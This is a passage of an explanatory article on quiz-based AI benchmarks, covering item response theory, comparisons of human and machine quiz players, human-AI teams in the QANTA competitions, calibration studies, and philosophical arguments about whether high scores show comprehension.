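The newest models in the study date from 2024, so AdvQA's score of 0.31 can't be taken as today's gap. Researchers can easily update the score by adding new models and reusing the same human answers. Bowman, in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, calls such sets "unfixably broken" as benchmarks but thinks they are promising for comparing the robustness of a known group of models. AdvScore is easier to defend for that purpose than as a permanent grade for a set of questions.

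### Later uses

Researchers have also used item response theory to find which ordinary benchmarks still separate machines from one another. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) analysed 18 language models' answers to 29 datasets. The reading test Quoref was among the best at distinguishing the strongest models of the time. Three other datasets, including the widely used SNLI and MNLI, no longer seemed to separate strong models.

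*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026) raises doubts about whether discriminability is a property of the problem itself. The study compared estimates of how sharply the same mathematics problems separated models in different languages. The average correlation between languages was only 0.10, and between English and Japanese it was slightly negative. The study concludes that discriminability depends on how a question is worded. Noisy estimates would also lower the correlation, but neither explanation makes it safe to assume that a good question will remain good in translation.

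The quiz tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel* used questions written by the AdvQA method. *AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026) applied the statistical approach to 9,690 questions about sound recordings, such as naming a film from its theme music. Many of the questions came from quiz websites. When people had to supply their own answers, they were right 32 per cent of the time. Eighteen models averaged 9 per cent, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 17 per cent. On the skill scale, people averaged about 0.05 and the models about −2.9.

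Item response theory ranked the 18 models in the same order as plain accuracy did. It was mainly useful for identifying weak questions, such as some that asked players to name a language but were too vague. Kabir and colleagues collected only 1,517 human answers, so at least 84 per cent of the questions had none. This casts little doubt on the overall gap between people and machines, because the gap is so large, but the difficulty estimates for most individual questions must depend entirely on the machines' answers.

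## Comparing human and machine players

When people and machines have similar scores, the choice of people tested can determine which side appears to be ahead. In January 2018 the Chinese company Alibaba announced that its system had given exactly the right answer to 82.44 per cent of questions on SQuAD, the benchmark about Wikipedia paragraphs, compared with 82.304 per cent for humans. In Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, Luo Si, a chief scientist at the company, hailed "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Some headlines went further, such as Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018).

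Alibaba's lead was about one question in 735. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2018) called the result "an academic milestone not a practical one" and thought the comparison with human readers was less impressive than it seemed.

The human score came from paid online workers, whose answers got no exact-match credit if they included one extra word. On the F1 measure, which gives partial credit, people had scored 92.6 in Jia and Liang's 2017 experiments. Much of the missing 18 per cent therefore probably reflects wording, not a failure to understand the paragraph. A system could learn the usual length of accepted answers from SQuAD's training questions, while a worker new to the task had to guess.

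### Which people, and which answers

Paid workers may also not try very hard. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger complain that many SQuAD questions are tedious, such as one that names two countries from a list in the passage and asks for the third. They contrast this with a quiz website that researchers built for an experiment, which people played without pay. When the researchers took it down, trivia fans made their own copy.

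Experts raise the human baseline, but they can still lose marks because of a bad answer key. SearchQA, a benchmark made from *Jeopardy!* clues, includes a question about who wrote an article about his riverboat days that grew into *Life on the Mississippi*. The key lists only "Mark Twain", so most scoring programs would reject his real name, Samuel Clemens, although the show's judges would accept either.

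Trivia contests have procedures for such cases. A quizbowl answer line may list what to accept, what to reject and when to ask the player to be more specific. If a player protests and the tournament director can't settle the matter, an outside expert decides from a written summary that doesn't identify the teams. On *Jeopardy!*, when a contestant gave "endoscope" for a fibre-optic instrument that surgeons use to look inside a patient, a separate panel decided during the game that this more general term was also correct.

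Strict marking can change a score by more than the gap between two systems. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) marked the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o to Japanese quiz questions in two ways. It got 83.6 per cent right when its answers had to match the answer key almost character for character, and 95.0 per cent when a second check also accepted other spellings. People would also score lower if their answers went through only the first check.

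Time and reference material also affect the baseline. On the University of Maryland's *NeurIPS 2020 Efficient QA* page, the organisers of a match between people and computers objected that earlier comparisons had used unskilled people or rules that favoured machines, so they set up three contests. Systems of up to 500 megabytes played people who had to signal instantly that they knew the answer. Larger systems played teams that could confer for thirty seconds, and systems of any size played teams that could also read extracts from search results. This is fairer than a single contest, but nobody knows what system size is equivalent to thirty seconds of discussion. The organisers also left out questions that many people wouldn't know, which must have helped the human players.

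### Recent quiz results

Machines now beat most human players on raw accuracy. Sugiura and colleagues report that systems based on language models have exceeded 90 per cent accuracy in AIO, a Japanese quiz-answering competition, well above human performance. In May 2026, Carroll reported that the Maryland system had correctly answered about 70 per cent of a recent set of quizbowl questions, compared with about 55 per cent for people. Boyd-Graber said that the computer was now better than "humans who are good at this".

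Results from live matches depend on the opponents. QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition* lists the wins of five human teams that each played seven matches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2024. The best team had 5.5 wins and the worst had none. GPT-4o won all four of its matches, GPT-4 won three of six, and Mistral's small 7-billion-parameter model won three of five. Together, the machines won 10 of their 15 matches against people, but even the weakest machine could have a good record if it played the bottom teams.

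Since 2025, the annual QANTA competition has put people and computers on the same teams. The 2026 contest added pictures, such as maps and artworks. According to QANTA's *Rules Overview*, people see each picture while the moderator reads the accompanying text, and computers receive it once that text has been read. Players can still interrupt a tossup, and the team that answers it correctly earns a bonus question, usually in three parts.

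Under QANTA's *Human Rules*, teams of up to three people draft computer players before each round, and the team with the worst record picks first. The people decide whether a computer may buzz on its own, may answer only when a person buzzes for it, or must stay silent. On each part of a bonus, they agree on their own answer, then choose whether to look at the computers' suggestions. If they look, they have five seconds to talk before their captain must answer or abstain.

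| Choice on each part of a bonus | Points |
|---|---|
| Answer correctly without looking at the AI | 10 |
| Look, then answer correctly | 5 |
| Look, then abstain when nobody had the right answer | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

Looking therefore makes sense only if it roughly doubles the team's chance of being right. A team that is more than 50 per cent sure of its own answer should never look, because looking can earn it at most 5 points. In 2025, when looking was free, people's own answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Under the 2026 rules, those rates would earn an average of 4.3 points without looking and 4.1 with it, before any points for abstaining. The new scoring thus tests whether people know when they need help.

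The system that led the 2026 leaderboard used two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 mini for tossups and GPT-4.1 for bonuses. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* reports that the system buzzed on 94.2 per cent of tossups and answered 72.5 per cent of those correctly. It got 89.1 per cent of bonus parts right.

The leaderboard gives one point for a correct tossup answer and deducts half a point for a wrong one. With no opponents, the winner's answers would have earned about 0.55 points per question. When the organisers simulated matches against recorded human buzzes, the winner averaged only 0.238, presumably because people often answered first.

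The bonus figures involve a simulated player, GPT-4o mini, rather than human partners. The paper describes "adoption" as how often human captains accepted the system's advice, but QANTA (2026) defines it as how often the simulated player did so. The winner's adoption rate of 33.8 per cent therefore doesn't measure human trust. The winner's help raised the simulated player's accuracy by 16.4 percentage points.

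QANTA's *Computer Rules* reduce a system's points in proportion to its size. A system that used half the permitted size would keep half its points, and one at the limit would get none. The contest therefore did not aim to find the strongest possible machine either. The leading models of late 2026 would very likely do better than a system built on GPT-4.1.

### Different strengths behind the same score

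Two players with the same total may have answered different questions. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, used a model called CAIMIRA to look for such differences in more than 300,000 responses from 155 people and about 70 AI systems. Ordinary item response theory gives each player one skill. CAIMIRA gives each player five, and estimates from a question's text how hard it is on each skill and how much each skill matters. If *s*ₖ is a player's level on skill *k*, *d*ₖ the question's difficulty and *r*ₖ the skill's relevance, the chance of a correct answer is

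*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = Σ *r*ₖ(*s*ₖ − *d*ₖ).

The relevances add up to 1. Suppose a question depends 80 per cent on interpreting indirect clues and 20 per cent on history. A player who is one point above the difficulty on the first skill and one point below it on the second has *x* = 0.6 and a 65 per cent chance of answering correctly. A player with the opposite strengths has a 35 per cent chance. On a question with the relevances reversed, their chances would swap, so they would have the same expected score on a test with equal numbers of the two kinds of question.

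Gor and colleagues took their questions from a quizbowl practice site and split each one into a series of items, each adding one more clue, for a total of 3,042 items. They used CAIMIRA to identify the five skills from the pattern of answers, then named each skill according to the kinds of question it was relevant to.

| Skill | Typical questions | Who did well |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive recall | Indirect descriptions of stories and characters, with few names | People |
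| History and events | Several linked facts about people, places and events | Large language models |
| Scientific facts | Specialised scientific concepts | People and large language models |
| Cultural records | Which author, composer or leader did what | Fairly easy for most players |
| Complex semantics | Well-known events in long, complicated sentences | Retrieval systems |

A typical history question asked who was killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging a French castle (Richard I). Large models often beat people on such questions. People did better than GPT-4 Turbo on abductive recall, where they had to work out what an indirect description referred to before they could remember its name.

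Many people took part, but the human data are limited. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues combined them into 20 "human agents". Only five of these were individuals. The rest were groups of 5, 10 or 15 people with similar skill, and when several members had answered the same question, the majority result counted. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 Turbo matched *individual* people on complex questions of this kind, so some of the human lead may come from the groups. They also filled in missing results by assuming that anyone who was right after one clue would have been right after later ones.

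Some retrieval systems had an advantage because they earned a point if the answer appeared anywhere in the documents they found, up to ten in all, whereas people and language models had to give the answer itself.

Gor and colleagues warn against treating the models' near-perfect scores on some questions as evidence of superhuman ability, because the questions had been public since 2011 and the models may have seen them in training. But prior exposure can't easily explain why humans did better on indirect clues, since it should have helped the models there too.

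Sugiura and colleagues found another difference using 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app. They expected language models to depend on Wikipedia more than people do, so they compared questions whose answers had their own Wikipedia article, only redirected to another article, or had no entry. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Answer's place in Wikipedia | GPT-4o, whole question | GPT-4o, first quarter of question | People |
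|---|---|---|---|
| Own article | 96.6 | 47.0 | 41.9 |
| Redirect | 92.2 | 42.6 | 41.1 |
| No entry | 87.3 | 26.3 | 40.5 |

GPT-4o's error rate rose from 3.4 per cent to 12.7 per cent when the answer had no Wikipedia article, while people's results hardly changed. Two other language models showed the same pattern. Wikipedia itself may not be the cause because, as the researchers acknowledge, things with their own article also tend to appear more often in other text.

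The overall gap between 95.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 41.6 per cent for people is much less informative. The app's players could answer before the end of the question, and many probably risked an early answer to beat their opponents, while GPT-4o read the whole question and had no opponent. The players' skill is also unknown.

Sugiura and colleagues also conclude that numerical answers are harder for language models than for people. The evidence from GPT-4o is weak when the model sees the whole question. It got 92.2 per cent of 141 questions with numerical answers right, 2.8 points below its overall score, and that difference could easily be chance. With three-quarters of the text, there was no gap. With a quarter, it got only 18.4 per cent right, but it is hard to guess a number before the question has made clear what to count.

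One easy question asked for a portable light, used in camping, whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch". Two-thirds of people answered "lantern", but GPT-4o often answered "torch", repeating a word from the clue instead of giving the name derived from it.

Together, these studies show that people and machines find different questions difficult, so the choice of questions can change the size of the gap and sometimes the winner. An organiser can favour people by adding indirect descriptions, or machines by adding questions about dates and battles. But people also differ from one another. An opera lover and a chemist may get the same score with few correct answers in common, and nobody concludes that only one of them understands the questions. To establish that machines answer in a fundamentally different way, researchers would need to show that machines differ from people more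 than people differ from one another.

The cause of a difference also matters. GPT-4o may have had trouble with answers outside Wikipedia simply because its training data contained less about them. Missing knowledge is a harder explanation to accept for its answer to the lantern question, because its training data surely covered lanterns. Whether such mistakes differ from human ones is a separate question from whether they count against comprehension.

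### Knowing when an answer is right

Players can also differ in calibration, or how well they judge their own answers. *GRACE* compared calibration in people and models as clues appeared. Sung and colleagues commissioned 243 pyramidal questions and held 93 matches, 55 of them between people and models. The matches involved 17 human teams and the same three models as the MIT event, which was part of the study.

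At their peak, around the middle of the question, the top quarter of human teams buzzed correctly more than twice as often as the best model. The other teams were less accurate than the best models for most of the question, but usually had a better balance of right and wrong buzzes. In a separate survey, 15 players gave a guess after every clue and noted whether they would have buzzed. When their guess was right, they were usually more than 50 per cent likely to buzz, compared with less than 45 per cent for the models. Further clues made people more willing to buzz on a right answer and models less willing.

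Some of the models' wrong answers were also much stranger than people's. When the correct answer was Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe". One player said the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at judging how well they knew it.

However, the design made the models more likely to be overconfident. Writers saw GPT-3.5's guesses as they worked, and the instructions encouraged clues that made it confidently wrong. Sung and colleagues also set each model's buzzing threshold using older, ordinary questions, and that threshold may be too low for questions written to mislead models. In every subject, GPT-4o even had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than people did, and it was unbeaten at MIT. The results are good evidence that strong human teams were better calibrated than the models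 of 2024, but weaker evidence about people in general.

Sung and colleagues also devised a measure called CalScore. At each clue, *c* is the model's confidence, *g* is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *h* is the share of human buzzes so far that were correct. Then

CalScore = 1 − *r*(average of (1 − *h*)*gc*),

where *r* rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, and lower scores are better. The factor 1 − *h* gives the most weight to clues that people haven't yet solved. All six models that the researchers scored did worse with this factor than without it, which they take as a sign of poor calibration compared with people. But the factor also reduces the credit for right answers late in the question, where models earn most of theirs, so some of this fall is built into the formula.

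The 2025 tournaments, which used newer systems, support the main finding. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that 20.0 per cent of people's buzzes were wrong, compared with 29.4 per cent of the AI players'.

The best models of 2026 did as well as a person on a different test of confidence. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how sure they were of each answer. Some questions required arithmetic or imagining moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book or for something almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day.

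The study used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always claims 25 per cent confidence should get 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while five other models did worse than the guesser would.

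The only human tester, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5 per cent of answers right and a Brier score of 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model, got 82.7 per cent right. Anyone who is right a share *a* of the time and always states *a* as their confidence gets a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*), which would be 0.208 for the tester and 0.143 for Gemini. The tester improved on this figure by 0.103 and Gemini by only 0.040, so the person seems to have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But one person can't represent people in general, and a quick search may have made it obvious which answers were safe.

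### People and machines on the same team

If people and machines fail on different questions, a mixed team should do better than either alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* tested this in 24 matches with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On each part of a bonus, the people first agreed on an answer. They could then see suggestions from two AI teammates, without penalty, before giving a final answer.

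| Bonus parts with a correct answer | Share |
|---|---|
| People's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI players, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AI players | 77.6% |
| At least one AI player or the people | 81.2% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The final answers were better than those of people or machines alone, but the two sides did not contribute equally. The people's first answers covered only 3.6 per cent of the parts that both AI players missed, while the AI players covered 38.4 per cent of the parts that the people missed. The question writers chose subjects that exposed known weaknesses of people or machines, so the balance could differ on ordinary questions.

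People were much more useful for choosing between answers. A random choice of AI player would have been right 59.4 per cent of the time, far below the team's result. Teams could often recognise a good answer that they hadn't been able to produce. In 5.5 per cent of cases where nobody started with the right answer, teams still reached it through discussion. A test that records only unaided answers would not measure this ability.

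The AI players' stated confidence helped people little. When people chose an answer because of its confidence score, they were right only 52.3 per cent of the time. Explanations that cited a particular clue were more useful. In one case, one AI player agreed with the people's answer at 95 per cent confidence, and another gave a different answer at 80 per cent. The people switched to the second player's answer because its explanation quoted the question, and that answer was correct.

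Agreement from an AI player could also mislead people. When one AI player gave the same wrong answer as the people and the other was right, the people stuck with their mistake in 64.5 per cent of cases. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes the opposite problem, in which teams that had discussed the correct answer, Luxembourg City, moved towards the AI players' suggestions of Bonn and Brussels.

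In the study Carroll's article describes, teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it would have helped, and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7 per cent. These figures suggest that people trust themselves slightly too much, although the article says the study found that they believe in themselves less than they should. In Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*, the researchers said they had expected players to rely too much on AI and were surprised how often skilled players kept their own answers and were right.

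On tossups, teams had to decide whether to let an AI player buzz without knowing what it would answer. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting AI players, though 73 per cent of the decisions came later than they should have. The ninth, a strong human team, muted its AI players too readily and lost points the AI players would have won.

Teams of middling trivia skill made the best use of AI advice, because stronger teams tended to ignore good advice and weaker teams tended to accept bad advice. All teams improved with practice. When the AI players disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1 per cent of the time at first and 75.0 per cent by the end, after about two hours of play.

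## Does a high score show comprehension?

Computers now answer more quiz questions correctly than most people do, and it is tempting to conclude that they understand the questions. The reasoning goes like this:

1. People who answer such questions well understand them.
2. The machine answers them as well as people do.
3. Therefore the machine understands them.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the opening statement is only about people. The argument also has to assume that machines, like people, get their right answers by understanding. A person who can multiply two ten-digit numbers almost certainly understands multiplication, but nobody thinks a pocket calculator does because it gets the same result.

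In people, answering correctly is strongly linked to understanding. In Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, one researcher says that for humans "understanding is a prerequisite for the ability to generate the correct text". But a quizbowl player can learn from old questions that a clue about a dying wish for a glass of wine refers to *The Magic Flute*, and know nothing else about the opera.

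*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) gives some idea of how often people and machines are right for an unintended reason. It used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Of the 2,334 correct rules that people stated, 122 (5 per cent) were not the rules the puzzles were meant to test. Of the 844 correct rules that AI models stated, 158 (19 per cent) were unintended. The percentages may be quite different for trivia, but on these puzzles a right answer was weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

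Whether the machine answers as well as people depends on which people took the test and how strict the marking was, as the SQuAD comparison showed. The philosophical objections are that even if the machine does answer as well as people, it doesn't follow that it understands.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued that no digital computer understands language merely by running a program, whatever its score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he first made this argument in 1980 against Roger Schank's research group at Yale, whose programs used stored background information to respond to English sentences. Some researchers said that these programs literally understood the sentences.

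Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book that identifies the symbols only by shape. In the version he wrote for Scientific American in 1990, one rule is to put a "squiggle-squiggle" sign next to a "squoggle-squoggle" sign. People outside hand in symbols that, unknown to him, are questions, and the symbols he hands back are correct answers. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, and so doesn't understand Chinese either.

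Searle applied this argument to Watson in a 2011 Wall Street Journal article, "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", which Warthen quotes at length in *Just FYI*. Searle summed up the argument as "Symbols are not meanings" and wrote that the symbols are "meaningless to Watson" because it has no way to get from symbols to what they mean.

Searle's argument would be the same whether Watson had answered every clue correctly or none, so a better score can't refute it. But the argument also can't be used to tell a good program from a bad one. It applies equally to a program that weighs evidence for hundreds of candidate answers and one that reads answers from a list, because both only manipulate symbols.

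The best-known reply to Searle is that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the baskets, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Boyd-Graber sees "some merit" in this. Turing described a similar case in 1948, in which a person follows written instructions for choosing chess moves. The person could beat an opponent outside the room without knowing the rules of chess, or even that the symbols are chess moves.

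Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His answer assumes that a person would share any understanding that the processes inside him produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample by the philosopher David Cole, who imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons don't understand English and would doubt that together they produce someone who does. They would be wrong, so the ignorance of the parts doesn't prove that the whole lacks understanding.

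The systems reply shows a gap in Searle's argument without showing that any particular system understands. To decide whether one does, we would need to know more about how it works.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The American philosopher Ned Block gave an example in which the way a machine works does seem to settle the matter. His 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* attacked the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

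Block imagined programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator then types C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

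Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability.

Unlike Searle, Block accepts that a computer could be intelligent, for example if it had general methods for learning and solving problems. He argues that two systems can behave identically even if only one is intelligent, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. He admits he can't say exactly what kind of processing intelligence requires.

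*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. One possible sign is that a machine with only pre-recorded replies can't discuss this morning's news. Block had anticipated that example, pointing out that an intelligent castaway like Robinson Crusoe wouldn't know the news either, and that the programmers could choose to imitate him.

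The more common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful English sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. The number of possible strings is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is a good answer to anyone who *defines* intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. It is a poor answer to someone who merely treats a long, sensible conversation as *evidence* of intelligence, because evidence only has to rule out explanations that could be true. Boyd-Graber prefers this kind of reply, which comes from Stuart Shieber, to the systems reply.

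For a quiz with fixed questions, however, the table of answers is small enough to build, and anyone with the answer key to SimpleQA could make Block's machine for it in an afternoon. A language model that has memorised part of a benchmark is partly such a machine. New questions prevent exact look-ups, but a program may still match a new clue to an old one with similar wording, as the systems trained on QANTA did with the Mughal emperors.

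In a 1985 essay, "Can Machines Think?", the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended Turing's test, arguing that it is much harder than its critics suppose. A short, unrestricted conversation can draw on almost anything a person knows about the world, so Dennett thought that nothing could pass without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He warned that this no longer holds if the organisers restrict the subject or the questions.

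A quiz has both restrictions, since it asks only for short, checkable answers and allows no follow-up. So Dennett's defence gives little support for treating a benchmark score as evidence of comprehension. It does support the quizbowl researchers' efforts to find questions that nobody could have prepared for.

### The octopus and the map

The language researchers Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects the form to something outside language, including what the speaker intends to communicate.

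Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but it is good at statistics and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the islanders.

At first the other islander notices nothing. When she describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can reply with vague praise and still seem to understand, because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks what she can do with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give useful advice.

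Today's language models can answer the question about the bear because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. The example therefore works only if the octopus has intercepted few messages on the subject. Bender and Koller's central claim is that no amount of form is enough to learn meaning, so it doesn't depend on how many messages the octopus has intercepted.

*Language Models Model Language* (2025) replies that the demand for "grounded meaning" comes from particular theories of language. It defends the linguist Mańczak's view that language is "the totality of texts". On that view, to master the relations within texts is to master language. Gonçalves similarly argues that the success of language models shows that machines can master language by deriving meaning from patterns of use. Both replies depend on how one defines language or meaning, so they are unlikely to persuade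 Bender and Koller.

A small language model trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan provides more direct evidence. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes the experiment, in which each journey consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" and "NW". The model learned to predict the next turn without seeing a map. It nearly always chose legal turns, but some of its routes implied impossible streets, and it did badly when the researchers forced it to take detours. The researchers concluded that it was very far from having recovered the true street map.

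Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from the model's internal states. They traced the errors to a separate part of the process, which sometimes failed to track the taxi's location. The directions therefore contained enough information to reconstruct the city's layout.

This is good evidence against the idea that a system can learn nothing about the world from form. But a model can represent how junctions connect without any concept of a street, and Bender and Koller could say that the octopus lacks exactly this kind of concept. A high quiz score can't settle the disagreement either. Most trivia questions ask for the name of something that has a certain relation to other things, such as the composer of an opera. Text records such relations very well, so a system could learn them without any contact with the things themselves.

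### Tests designed for people

The objections from Searle and from Bender and Koller would apply to language models no matter how well they performed. Psychologists and test designers raise a more practical concern about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test can have construct validity for one group and lack it for another.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a short exam works for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people make only a few of these mistakes. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define the form wrongly and also write incorrect haikus, so a few questions are enough to detect the mistake.

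They put this formally. An interpretation *f* of a concept assigns 1 to every string that it counts as a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other string. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *F*ₕ the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for every *f* in *F*ₕ,

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

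Only people who have understood the concept get every question in *S* right. The same questions are a valid test for language models when *F*ₗ, the set of interpretations that models can have, equals *F*ₕ, the set that people can have. A model that gets every question right but has a wrong interpretation has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages that the Russian minister Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

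The condition *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ is stricter than necessary. The test would still work if models made only some of people's mistakes, or made strange mistakes that the questions happened to catch. It would fail if a model could misunderstand something and still answer every question correctly, so evidence that people and machines make different errors in quizzes isn't enough to invalidate a quiz.

To look for such misunderstandings, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then checked whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could also recognise examples of it, produce its own and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme. But when completing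 a poem whose first line ended with "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

| Task after a correct definition | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise examples | 0.55 | about 28% | 24–33% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% | 23–62% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% | 29–52% |

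The first two columns of numbers differ for recognising examples because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task. A model can get half of those yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so after doubling, a score of 1 means no better than chance. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. But it halves the figures for all three tasks, when the researchers had doubled only those for recognising examples.

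The post's point about the missing human baseline is stronger. Mancoridis and colleagues assumed that anyone who can define a concept can use it, but students often memorise definitions that they can't apply. Their paper gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't measure how often people make mistakes on the same tasks. The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, which seems reasonable for rhyme schemes but less obvious for game theory.

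Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether giving a definition was too easy to serve as a keystone. In a simulation, they also required correct answers to some recognition questions, and the models' later results were only modestly better. But they seem to have credited a model with understanding a concept only if it then got ten more questions right. A model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly would get ten in a row right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

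A second experiment tested whether models agreed with themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged what it had produced. The reported scores are double the actual rates of contradiction, which were about 11 per cent on average, 32 per cent for GPT-4o and less than 2 per cent for the reasoning model o3-mini. These large differences suggest that this kind of incoherence is a fault of particular models and is not inevitable in language models.

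In a third experiment, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. The grades were wrong about 31 per cent of the time. Claude, for instance, correctly said that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked the answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues count every such disagreement as a failure to understand, though plenty of people who know what a cousin is would make the same mistake.

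The study is good evidence that a correct definition was a weaker sign of understanding in these models than it would be in a person. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages don't describe the leading models of late 2026. The study also provides little direct evidence about trivia, because it concerns concepts, which Mancoridis and colleagues distinguish from facts such as the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth.

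Quiz writers assume that someone who recognises an obscure clue about an opera usually knows the plot and the composer too. Machines may not store related facts together in this way. For example, the systems that *Trick Me If You Can* tested could name the battle when given Tecumseh's death, but could not name Tecumseh when given the battle.

Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a score predicts results on more questions of the same kind. A model that gets 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95 per cent on another sample. Concluding that the model can also use the same knowledge in other ways requires further evidence.

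### What failure shows

Failing a set of questions might show that a machine lacks comprehension, even if passing doesn't prove that it has it. This is the idea behind the "minimum bar", which requires a machine to equal people on the questions before anyone can credit it with human-like intelligence. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber similarly say that a machine that fails the Winograd schemas "does not evince intelligence", or at least not the human kind.

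Answering correctly is not a minimum bar for understanding most factoid questions. Anyone who reads English can understand the SimpleQA question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, but hardly anyone knows the answer. To understand a question, a person has to know what would count as an answer, but doesn't have to know the correct one.

A wrong answer can still show whether a player understood the question. A player who names the wrong computer scientist when asked about an award has probably understood the question. A machine that answers "Don Cheadle" when asked for a US president has probably missed part of it. Most benchmarks give both answers zero, which discards the best evidence a wrong answer offers about comprehension. Even an answer of the wrong type doesn't prove that the machine misunderstood if it had to give an answer, as Watson did in Final Jeopardy.

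The minimum bar is easier to defend when the question contains everything needed to answer it, as in a test of reading or logic. Even then, a machine may have the relevant ability and still fail. Queloz and Beckmann describe research on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Researchers found that a language model had a mechanism for correctly judging whether the conclusion followed, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the statements sometimes outweighed it. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than one about apples being fruits.

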